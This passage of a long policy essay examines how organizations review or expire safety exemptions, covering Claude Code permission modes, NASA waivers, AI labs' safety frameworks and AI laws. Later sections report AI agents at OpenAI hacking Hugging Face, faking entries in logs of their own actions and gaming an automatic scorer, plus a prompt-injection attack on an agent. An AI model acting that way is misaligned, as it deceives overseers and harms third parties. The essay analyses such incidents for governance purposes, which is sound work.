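It fits auto mode less well. Anthropic published the classifier's 17% miss rate at the start, paid outsiders to find more failures and fixed some of them, rather than assuming the classifier was reliable. For a user who would otherwise have chosen bypass mode, auto mode also adds a safeguard. Anthropic reports that Gusto, a payroll company, adopted it because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to skip the checks entirely. If many others did the same, the share of sessions that start in bypass mode should have fallen well below 25% since August,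 and Anthropic could check this in its own records.

Rehberger's argument for isolation is stronger. After his August attack, he advised running unattended agents in a container, virtual machine or operating-system sandbox, with limited network access and no passwords within reach. Willison agreed that a sandbox is the only safe option if an attacker might target the agent. Anthropic itself recommended something similar in March. A classifier makes dangerous actions less likely, while isolation limits the damage from those it misses, so evidence that the classifier had improved did not show that isolation was unnecessary.

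### Deciding which prompts to keep

If people stop reading after 50 prompts, a company should prompt them only for actions that deserve attention. Lindqvist, the head of security in the earlier example, could disable bypass mode in the settings she controls and let her 40 engineers use auto mode for ordinary coding. She could then write an ask-rule for each command that changes the company's live systems, which makes Claude Code prompt the user even in auto mode. An engineer who sees two such prompts a week is more likely to read them than one who sees 50 a day.

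She should not rely on engineers telling the agent "don't deploy until I've looked at it". The classifier treats such a message as a reason to block, but according to Anthropic it looks for the message in the conversation each time. Claude Code condenses the earlier parts of a long conversation, which can remove the instruction. A deny-rule blocks matching commands in every mode, regardless of what is in the conversation.

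Even these rules have gaps, because they match the text of a command, and the same command can often be written another way. Anthropic warns that the rules are not a security boundary. Lindqvist should therefore also keep the passwords for the live systems off the machines where the agents run.

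## Choosing a review: scheduled renewal or automatic expiry

Lindqvist's engineers will keep granting permissions to their agents, most of which will have no end date unless she sets one. She can give each permission either a scheduled review or an automatic expiry. Both designs lead to the same decision if a conscientious person considers the case on the right day, but not if that person is busy, has left the company or never saw the reminder.

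### If nobody acts

Suppose that each review renews an exemption with probability r, and that earlier reviews have no influence on later ones. The exemption lasts exactly n periods if reviewers renew it n − 1 times and then end it, which has a probability of r^(n−1) × (1 − r). Averaging over all values of n gives a short formula:

average duration = 1 / (1 − r) periods

If reviewers renew exemptions 95% of the time at quarterly reviews, the average exemption lasts 20 quarters, or five years. If they renew only half the time, the average falls to six months. These rates are illustrative. At the 95% rate, about half of all exemptions end within three and a half years, but 36% last more than five years and 13% last more than ten.

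The formula assumes that every review takes place. Let a be the chance that anyone acts when the date arrives. Under a scheduled review, the exemption ends only if someone acts and decides against it, so it lasts an average of 1 / (a(1 − r)) periods. Under automatic expiry, it continues only if someone acts and renews it, so it lasts an average of 1 / (1 − ar) periods.

| Chance that someone acts | Renewal rate when they do | Average under scheduled review | Average under automatic expiry |
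|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 5 years | 5 years |
| 90% | 95% | 5.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 50% | 95% | 10 years | 6 months |
| 100% | 50% | 6 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 50% | 1 year | 4 months |

Automatic expiry helps when a company forgets to review an exemption, but not when a reviewer remembers every date and approves every request. In the first row, the choice between scheduled renewal and automatic expiry makes no difference.

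The assumption that reviews are independent is also optimistic, because a reviewer who sees four earlier approvals on a form will probably find it easier to add a fifth. Renewal rates also differ between exemptions. Suppose that half of a company's exemptions have a renewal rate of 50% and the other half 95%. In the first round, reviewers renew 72.5% of them, and putting that figure into the formula gives an average life of about 11 months. The true average is two years and nine months, because the exemptions with the 95% rate last so much longer. A company should therefore look at the age of its oldest exemptions as well as its overall renewal rate.

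### Reviews at NASA and in ordinary offices

After the shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 items in its most serious category. Failure of an item in this category could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, in some cases only if a backup also failed. More than 36% of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

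NASA then went through its waivers one by one. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* reports that a two-year review reduced the total from nearly 6,000 to about 500. This total covers every known violation of the shuttle's engineering and safety requirements, which is probably why it is larger than the Board's. A smaller count doesn't prove that the shuttle was safer, since officials can close a waiver by fixing the problem, finding that it no longer exists or rewriting the requirement. But managers could track 500 known problems far more easily than 6,000. The shuttles also stayed on the ground during the review, an advantage few organizations have.

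The Board did not trust NASA to keep this up through good intentions. It wanted an independent engineering authority to take charge of all technical requirements and waivers, Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Board member Stephen Turcotte. Such an authority addresses the renewal rate, which an end date does not affect.

Many companies review their staff's access to computer systems in much the same way. Every quarter or year, managers receive a list of people and the systems each can reach, and they confirm or remove each permission. Auditors often ask to see these reviews, so they usually take place, but it is harder to tell whether managers think about their answers. There are few reliable public figures on how often managers approve access, and a high rate wouldn't prove that they approve it without thinking, since most employees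 need most of their access.

A company can measure this itself by adding a few entries that should fail, such as an account for an employee who doesn't exist, and counting how many the managers catch. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands worked on the same principle.

Administrators who run access reviews in Entra, Microsoft's service for managing accounts, have to choose what happens when a reviewer doesn't respond. The system can leave the user's access unchanged, remove it, approve it or follow an automatic recommendation based on whether the user has signed in recently. If the administrator chooses to leave access unchanged, it continues even when no reviewer responds. Choosing removal instead makes access expire automatically unless a reviewer approves it.

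### Four systems with end dates

Google's Chrome browser has a system called origin trials for testing experimental features, which grew out of an earlier failure. Browser makers used to add a prefix such as "-webkit-" to the names of experimental styling features to show that the features might change, but developers used them on live websites anyway. By 2016, so many sites relied on the "-webkit-" names that Mozilla added support for them to its rival browser, Firefox, to keep those sites working.

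In a Chrome origin trial, a developer registers a website and receives a token that turns on the feature for visitors to that site. The browser ignores the token after its end date, so nobody at Google has to remember to switch the feature off. A trial normally runs for up to six versions of Chrome. A team that wants more time can ask for up to three more versions at once, but has to show progress towards a public standard. Because an end date alone does not deal with websites' dependence on the feature, there is usually also a usage cap, which lets Chrome disable the feature if it appears in more than 0.5% of all page loads.

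The trials do end. In 2021, Google tested FLoC, which targeted advertisements by grouping people with similar browsing habits. The trial ended that July after widespread criticism, and Google replaced FLoC with a different proposal instead of releasing it.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many computers, had interfaces that stayed in beta too long. Ingress, which directs outside traffic to the right program, was in beta for almost five years, from 2015 to 2020, while companies built on it as if it were finished. The project then began requiring developers to declare a beta interface obsolete within about nine months or three releases, whichever is longer. By then they should have a finished version or a new beta to replace it. The old one keeps working for at least another nine months or three releases so that users can move.

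Releasing a new beta is a loophole, but a visible one, because the developers have to publish each new version and users notice it. An interface for managing heavy traffic went through three betas between 2020 and 2023 before it was finished, which was still quicker than Ingress. Kubernetes later went further and turned new beta interfaces off by default, so that fewer people would come to depend on them by accident.

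Airlines use the strictest of these systems. An aircraft can often fly safely with a broken part, and a document called the minimum equipment list sets out which parts can be broken and under what conditions. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts these defects into four categories. Category A defects have individual deadlines. An airline has three days to repair a category B defect, ten for category C and 120 for category D, not counting the day it found the defect. After the deadline, the aircraft may not take off until the defect is repaired.

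The FAA lets approved airlines extend the repair deadlines for category B and C defects themselves, but not for A or D. The airline must tell the agency within 24 hours, and the agency can withdraw this permission if the airline abuses it. Airlines don't have to argue about how urgent each defect is, because the regulator decided that before the part broke. A grounded aircraft also costs its owner money every hour, so the person who wants the exemption has a strong reason to fix the problem.

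The fourth system covers the certificates that browsers use to check that they have reached the real website. In 2012 a new certificate could last five years. Browser makers and the companies that issue certificates have since reduced the limit in steps, to 398 days in 2020 and 200 days in March 2026. It will fall to 100 days in 2027 and 47 days in 2029. Shorter lifetimes help protect websites against stolen keys, a protection Microsoft lost when it stopped rotating its own keys.

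Almost every website certificate is renewed, yet the system works, contrary to the simple model, because each renewal depends on a test. The website's owner must prove at set intervals that they still control the site's name, which a computer can do in seconds. The certificates' short lifetimes also push owners to automate the process, since few people would do it by hand eight times a year. A high renewal rate is much less worrying when each renewal requires fresh evidence that a person or computer checks.

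### How end dates lose their force

Lawmakers also use automatic expiry, through sunset clauses. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let American investigators obtain business records and other "tangible things" with an order from a secret court. Congress set the section to expire at the end of 2005, then extended it nine times, for between five weeks and four and a half years each time.

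Congress passed four of these renewals between 2009 and 2011, while the National Security Agency was using the section to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public learned of this only in 2013, through a leak by the former contractor Edward Snowden. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, then found no threat to the United States in which the phone program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress had renewed the section on schedule, but the public could not properly debate a program it had never heard of. A reviewer needs to see how people have used an exemption as well as the text that allows it.

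The sunset clause eventually took effect in June 2015, when Congress let the section lapse for about a day, then restored it with a ban on bulk collection. In 2020 the House and the Senate each passed a bill to extend it again but never agreed on a single text, and it lapsed on 15 March. Under a scheduled review, the same disagreement would have left the power in place. Even after the lapse, investigators could keep using the power for cases that had begun earlier.

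Another weakness is that people who miss a deadline often have a good reason for wanting more time. From January 2016, the industry's rules banned new certificates that used SHA-1, an outdated method. Within weeks, the payment company Worldpay found that thousands of its card terminals could not work with anything newer. Shops would have been unable to take payments, so Mozilla agreed to let a supplier issue a few more SHA-1 certificates. The decision was reasonable, public and limited to one company, but anyone who expects an extension has less reason to prepare for the next deadline.

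Expiry can also cause failures. On 6 December 2018, tens of millions of customers of the British mobile network O2 lost their data service because a certificate had expired in software made by Ericsson. In March 2023, Reddit went down for 314 minutes during a Kubernetes upgrade. The new version had removed an old label that the project had long planned to retire. Nobody had checked what depended on the label, and the engineers on duty didn't know that part of Reddit's network still used it.

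The credit agency Equifax had a worse problem, because what expired was a protection. Equifax used a device to inspect encrypted traffic for signs of attack, and the device needed a valid certificate to work. According to congressional investigators, the certificate had lapsed 19 months before anyone replaced it, and traffic kept flowing uninspected. During that time, hackers spent 76 days stealing the personal data of about 148 million people. Staff noticed the suspicious traffic almost as soon as they installed a new certificate in July 2017. Automatic expiry is safe only if the system returns to a protected state afterwards.

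A deadline also doesn't help if the exemption is dangerous on the first day. In August 2008, a temperature probe heater on a Spanair aircraft in Madrid was running on the ground, when it should have been off. A technician disconnected the heater, which the minimum equipment list allowed. The crew then tried to take off without extending the flaps, no alarm warned them, and 154 people died. Investigators thought one faulty relay could have caused both the overheating and the alarm's failure, although they couldn't prove it. A ten-day limit makes no difference to a flight that leaves an hour later, so whoever grants the exemption still has to consider what else the fault might indicate.

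### What the AI companies' frameworks allow

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework of safety rules for models that might help cause a catastrophe. A company may sometimes want to depart from its framework temporarily. Readers should be able to tell from the framework who can approve this, when the approval expires and whether outsiders will be told.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, gives the final decision on risk to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. If a major part of their argument is that rival models pose similar risks anyway, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that describes its protections. It must then follow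 that description or track and report any noteworthy deviations, including temporary ones.

This disclosure rule is unusual in mentioning temporary changes, but it doesn't set an end date for them. Disclosure is also slow, because each report covers the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. A deviation that began the day after that date could go unreported for about seven months.

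In its policy, Anthropic promises "a strong attempt" to ensure that changes do not significantly increase risk, but only for "ongoing (as opposed to temporary)" changes. The policy doesn't define how long a temporary change may last, so a manager could keep a risky arrangement under the weaker standard by continuing to call it temporary. Treating any deviation as ongoing after, say, 60 days would close this gap.

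Anthropic sets dates for its safety goals. In February 2026, it set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for building an internal system that could find ways around its classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished on 6 October and describes the comparison it used. Anthropic could keep a similar public list of departures from its rules, leaving out sensitive details.

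At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the post that accompanied the framework's April 2025 version. In the same post, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. It would still keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

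These are good conditions for granting an exemption, but the passage has none for ending it. If the rival withdrew its system after a month, OpenAI would not have to restore the old requirement. OpenAI has a chance to fix this, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also relies on the company's own governance bodies to decide whether the case for a model's safety is good enough. It has no separate procedure for temporary exemptions, so it has no rule for when they expire.

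| Framework | Who decides | Does a temporary departure expire? | Do outsiders hear about it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and trust in some cases | No end date | Yes, if noteworthy, usually in the next Risk Report |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Company leadership, advised by an internal group | No end date for an adjustment prompted by a rival | Yes, for that kind of adjustment |
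| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Internal governance bodies | No specific rule | No specific rule |

By the Columbia board's standard, all three programs decide their own margins. Anthropic has some outside checks, including a yearly review of whether it followed its own procedures. It must also commission a full external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the published version omits important information. Otherwise the trust can ask for one. The trust had not done so for the August 2026 report, though METR reviewed parts of that report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's staff disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, though it did neither.

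### Changing the rule instead

A company that writes its own rules can relax a rule instead of granting an exemption. In 2024, Anthropic found that it had completed a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Anthropic (2026) still says on its policy updates page that the delay had allowed better tests, and that the new policy extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The longer interval may well have improved the tests, but it doubled the time allowed for all evaluations, whereas an exemption would have covered only the late set.

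Anthropic made a more significant change in May 2025, about a week before it first activated a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. It amended a footnote so that the standard's security requirements no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference. The argument is plausible, but it would be more convincing if Anthropic had made it well before the standard was due to apply.

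In February 2026, the company also dropped a promise to stop training a model that reached a dangerous level unless it could be sure the model was safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who did not want the company "tying [ourselves] to the mast". However, the purpose of setting a limit in advance is to bind the company later.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects any leading company to change a threshold that a model has technically crossed if crossing it seems harmless. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, since a company that could never loosen a rule would never write a strict one. But he thinks companies should need much stronger reasons to do so than they do now, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold.

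Rule changes are at least easier for outsiders to check than informal exemptions. Anthropic publishes each new version of its rules with a list of what changed, and there were nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Outsiders can compare the date of each change with what the company was about to release.

### A restriction that stayed and an exemption nobody saw

In May 2025, Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections for a new model, Claude Opus 4. They included classifiers that block help with biological weapons and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company could not rule out that Opus 4 needed them. Anthropic was still evaluating the model, and might return to the weaker ASL-2 protections if it found that Opus 4 did not need ASL-3.

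Anthropic kept the protections without saying, in its July 2026 policy or the list of changes, whether Opus 4 had needed them. The answer hardly mattered by then, because the company had more capable models and a stronger reason for the same safeguards. In the policy, it promises to "maintain or improve" them for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. This is promotion because Anthropic wrote a lasting commitment into its policy, though for a different reason from the original one.

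The default also suited the decision, because doing nothing while Anthropic was unsure left the safeguards on. The drawbacks were some extra computing and some blocked requests from legitimate researchers. Anthropic offered those researchers exemptions from certain classifiers after vetting them, and it continued monitoring and kept the right to turn the classifiers back on. Its description of these exemptions covers scope and misuse but mentions no end date.

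Meanwhile, a much larger exemption was in effect by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting meant for internal use that turned off blocking and logging. From May 2025 to April 2026, it applied to the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors had vetted them, often poorly.

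Anthropic later had a model search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The harm therefore seems to have been small, but Anthropic concluded that other similar gaps were now more likely to exist.

A scheduled review took place during those eleven months and missed the gap. Anthropic published a Risk Report in February 2026 without considering the contractors' platforms as a source of risk, and has since raised its rating for that period from "very low" to "low". Quarterly expiry might not have caught the gap either. The setting would have needed three renewals before April, and at a 95% renewal rate it would have had an 86% chance of getting all three. The renewal form would have needed a question about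 who was using the setting, because its users included 50,000 people who did not work at Anthropic.

Anthropic has since made another provisional decision. On 30 November 2026, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause has a purpose, but not yet a condition anyone could check. A reviewer would want to know which measures have to improve, by how much, and whether employees may keep using the unreleased models in the meantime.

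### Picking a default for each decision

Lindqvist can choose a design for each decision instead of one for the whole company. She can ask whether it would be easier to repair the mistake of wrongly ending something or of wrongly letting it continue.

| Decision | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|
| A test runs without the misuse classifier | The classifier comes back on at the end date |
| An engineer lets an agent run a command without asking | The permission ends after 30 days and the prompt returns |
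| A monitor watches the company's agents | It stays on, and a yearly review checks whether it still works |
| On-call staff have an emergency login that skips a normal check | It continues past its review date, but Lindqvist gets an alert every day until someone decides |

Automatic expiry is risky for the emergency login, because if the login expired during an outage, the company might be unable to repair its own systems. A scheduled review is better here, provided that an overdue review becomes steadily harder to ignore.

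Exemptions that expire can have a limit on renewals. With three-month periods and at most two renewals, no exemption lasts longer than nine months, even if reviewers approve every request. After that, the owner has to end the exemption or request a lasting change to the rule, with evidence. A different person should approve each renewal, and each request should include something new, such as a test result or a list of who has used the exemption since the last approval.

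She should also find out early what will break when each exemption ends. A week before one expires, her team can switch it off for ten minutes during working hours and see who complains. If Reddit's engineers had first removed the old label on a test copy of their network, they might have found the problem there.

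## Reviews forced from outside: regulators, laws and investigators

Lindqvist can put an end date on every exemption in her company, but her chief executive can overrule her, and people outside the company may never find out. Some exemptions need a reviewer who gains nothing from them and has the power to end them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has filled this role for medicines since 1992, when it began approving some drugs before anyone had shown that they helped patients.

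### A drug that stayed on sale after failing its trial

Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious condition if it improves an early measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For example, the FDA might approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumors, before anyone knows whether it prolongs life. The approval is provisional, on the written condition that the manufacturer run a confirmatory trial to test for the real benefit.

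In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. In its approval letter, the FDA required the manufacturer to complete a second trial. That trial enrolled about 1,700 women, and its results came out in 2019. Roughly 11% of the women gave birth before 35 weeks, whether they had received Makena or a placebo. The drug did not help the babies either (Axios, *FDA pulls Makena approval, leaves patients without preterm birth treatment*, 2023).

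In 2020, FDA officials proposed withdrawing the approval. The manufacturer asked for a hearing, which the FDA held in October 2022. A panel of outside experts voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. WNYC's *FDA pulls the only approved drug for preventing premature birth* reports that Covis Pharma, which by then owned the drug, agreed in March 2023 to withdraw it but wanted several months to wind down. The FDA refused and ended the approval on 6 April 2023, about four years after the trial failed.

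The company had a financial reason to keep arguing. Fierce Pharma's *Covis finally pulls preterm birth drug Makena after 12-year accelerated approval odyssey* reports that Makena's annual sales peaked at $387 million in 2017, though they had fallen to $122 million two years later. The company's case also deserved a hearing, because Makena was the only drug approved for its purpose, and the company and the FDA drew opposite conclusions from the same analysis of several earlier trials.

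The approval stayed in force during the dispute, so each month of delay gave the company another month of sales. If the FDA had been able to suspend the approval when the trial failed, the company would have wanted the quickest possible hearing. But suspension would have denied some women a drug that might still have turned out to work.

Confirmatory trials can also run late. In September 2022, the US health department's inspector general reported that 104 of the 278 drug applications with accelerated approval had unfinished trials. Most of these were on schedule, but 35 applications, about one in eight of all those with accelerated approval, had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four had trials between five and twelve years late. The count excludes trials that finished late, so it understates how often companies miss their dates.

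Congress tightened the rules that December. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, while the company still needs the approval. The agency must set conditions for the trial, such as a target completion date, by the time of approval, and the company must report its progress every 180 days. A company that does not pursue the trial diligently breaks the law. Congress also gave the FDA a faster way to withdraw a drug, replacing the kind of hearing that Makena's manufacturer received with a meeting and a written appeal.

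An accelerated approval still does not expire when its trial fails or runs late, so the FDA has to act to end it. A law-firm note on JD Supra predicts that even manufacturers that don't start their trials early will probably get an adequate chance to propose solutions before they lose approval. The European Union's version, the conditional authorization, expires after one year unless it is renewed, and the manufacturer has to apply for each renewal.

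### What the law requires when a test becomes real work

The AI laws in California, New York and the European Union mostly require companies to assess risks, write down what they find and report some of it. None of them requires a company to get a regulator's approval before it uses a new AI model. The federal vetting that limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers in June 2026 was officially voluntary.

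California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". A move from testing to widespread internal work should therefore prompt a review, but the company designs the review, and the law does not define "extensively".

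The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It does this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. SB 53 gives the office no power to inspect a laboratory or stop a test.

If Lindqvist's company is large enough for SB 53 to apply, it may not have to report anything new to the state when 40 engineers start using Hanley's model, because 40 people may not count as extensive use. If thousands of employees have the model by April, the state may not receive a summary until July. The engineers might have moved on to another model by then, since Anthropic's staff had access to models only two to four months before the public in 2026.

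SB 53 is stricter about releases. A company has to publish a report on a new model by the time it makes the model available to outsiders, unless those outsiders' main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. This applies whatever the company calls the release. Google waited 22 days to publish a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro because it considered the release experimental, but a company covered by SB 53 could not delay its report for that reason today.

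A company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An informal exemption is harder for the state to discover. The state may be most likely to learn of one from an employee, since SB 53 protects safety staff who tell the authorities about violations or a serious danger.

New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought it closer to California's law and set a start date of 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also requires summaries of risks from internal use. As introduced, it lets a company report less often than every three months only if the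 state agrees, which is a useful difference from SB 53.

The bill also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating an advanced model in New York without a current disclosure statement, which expires unless the developer renews it at least every two years. But the statement covers details such as the company's name, addresses and owners, not its safeguards. The penalty for not filing one is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. Over a year, the daily penalty adds up to $365,000, less than a tenth of one percent of the smallest affected company's revenue.

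The European Union's AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its maker puts it on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. According to its preamble, the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes. Those processes must also not be essential to a product or service for others, or affect people's rights. A coding model used inside an AI company may or may not qualify, because the code it writes may end up in the product.

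European duties therefore begin mainly at release, though a company may have to notify the European Commission earlier, within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 training operations. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign its safety chapter promise a report on each of their most powerful models by the time of release. They must update the report if something seriously undermines their case that the risks are acceptable, and at least every six months for their most capable models.

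| Law | New duty when testing becomes real work | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A review under the company's own framework before extensive internal use; a public report at release | Office of Emergency Services receives the summaries; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
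| EU AI Act | Often none for purely internal work; documentation and, for the most powerful models, risk assessment at release | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European penalties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission can also ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The delays it proposed in November 2025 were mainly for AI systems in high-risk uses and did not change that date. California has not yet decided much about how SB 53 will work in practice. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the state's choices to affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

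### The attack that fell below California's threshold

OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face was the first serious test of SB 53, and California concluded that the company did not have to report it. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the attack did not meet the law's threshold.

SB 53 requires a company to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Three of the four kinds involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents tampered with records of their own actions, but mainly to fool an automatic scorer, and lawyers could argue over whether a scorer counts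 as monitoring.

New York will require reports within 72 hours, but this would probably have made no difference, because a shorter deadline does not help if the company does not have to report the incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the two laws' definitions of catastrophic risk as identical.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A lower threshold would be sensible. An exemption that lets an agent attack another company deserves review even if the damage is small, because the next attack could use the same gap.

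The states had other laws to use. In August a group of them, including Alabama, demanded in a letter that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack until it met certain conditions, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI had already ended the ExploitGym runs, but it kept testing models without classifiers, so the letter does not seem to have ended the wider exemption.

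California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes these protections" while training and experimenting with models. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

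Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. A defendant would need 400 violations to owe $1 million, so the fines matter less than Bonta's request for a court order forcing OpenAI to change its practices. If a judge grants one, OpenAI could no longer restore the old arrangement just by amending its own policy. But the lawsuit came almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and by then the company had rewritten many of its rules.

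The investigation may already have produced information that OpenAI had not volunteered. According to Xinhua, the state claims that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents in tests more than 80 times but had made only 27 of these cases public. No court has ruled on this claim, and the two figures may be based on different definitions of an incident. If they are comparable, OpenAI had disclosed at most a third of the cases.

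### Six days at OpenAI

The independent inquiry into the July attack depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at the company between 29 July and 16 August. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI did not pay the investigators but gave them computing credits, and they used about $400,000 worth.

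OpenAI limited the inquiry to 26 June through 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The limit excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May and the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why, including one OpenAI had requested about whether ExploitGym itself had encouraged the misbehavior.

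OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 records of agents' work and received about 200 more on request, but the full contents of the message board came late on the last day. They wrote in their draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited them back.

After the second visit, they warned that their records covered only a minority of the agents' activity. OpenAI checked and put the share at roughly 30%. It then supplied a much larger set, which brought the total to about 1,300 records and covered just over 90% of the activity on the message board.

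The investigators learned from the extra records, only on their third visit, that agents had successfully faked some entries in the records of their own actions. They found such entries in at least 96 records, about 7% of the total, though all the ones they noticed were small tests. If the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, its report would have missed this.

The inquiry also corrected the usual explanation of the attack. KQED reported that, according to OpenAI, the models expected to find the test's answers at Hugging Face. But METR and Redwood told Fortune that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could make their cheating look legitimate.

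The investigators had no legal power to demand any of this evidence, but they could say in a public report that it was incomplete, and OpenAI had reason to avoid that. This kind of pressure works only on a company that has already agreed to an inquiry and cares what readers will think of it.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the inquiry's general scope and terms, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR reports that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. It also acknowledges that the investigators made some judgment calls in drafting to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again. They stand by their findings, but investigators with a legal right of access would not need to consider whether a company would invite them back.

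The investigators also could not run the research model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked even its own researchers from using it. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could repeat the test with a monitor switched on. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to get through the records, though it had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out.

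The inquiry produced the best public account of how the agents behaved, but its agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and its planned fixes. It therefore could not determine whether OpenAI should have run the test without monitoring or whether the company's new rules would work.

### Incidents as triggers

An incident can make people reconsider an exemption within days. Anthropic began reviewing its own evaluations two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, so the evidence had been in its records for at least 12 weeks. The disclosure gave staff a vivid example of what they might find, though nothing new had happened in Anthropic's own tests to make the search more urgent.

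News from another company does not always have this effect. The UK's AI Security Institute went ahead with its own test four days after OpenAI's announcement, perhaps because it had planned for internet access and OpenAI's failure looked like a different problem.

| Trigger | From first evidence to action | What people reconsidered |
|---|---|---|
| Makena's failed trial | About 19 months to the proposed withdrawal and four years to the final one | One drug |
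| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | About eight weeks from the first signs in May | Isolation and monitoring in training and evaluations |
| Anthropic's break-ins | At least 12 weeks, then two days after OpenAI's announcement | Evaluation runs that could have reached the internet |
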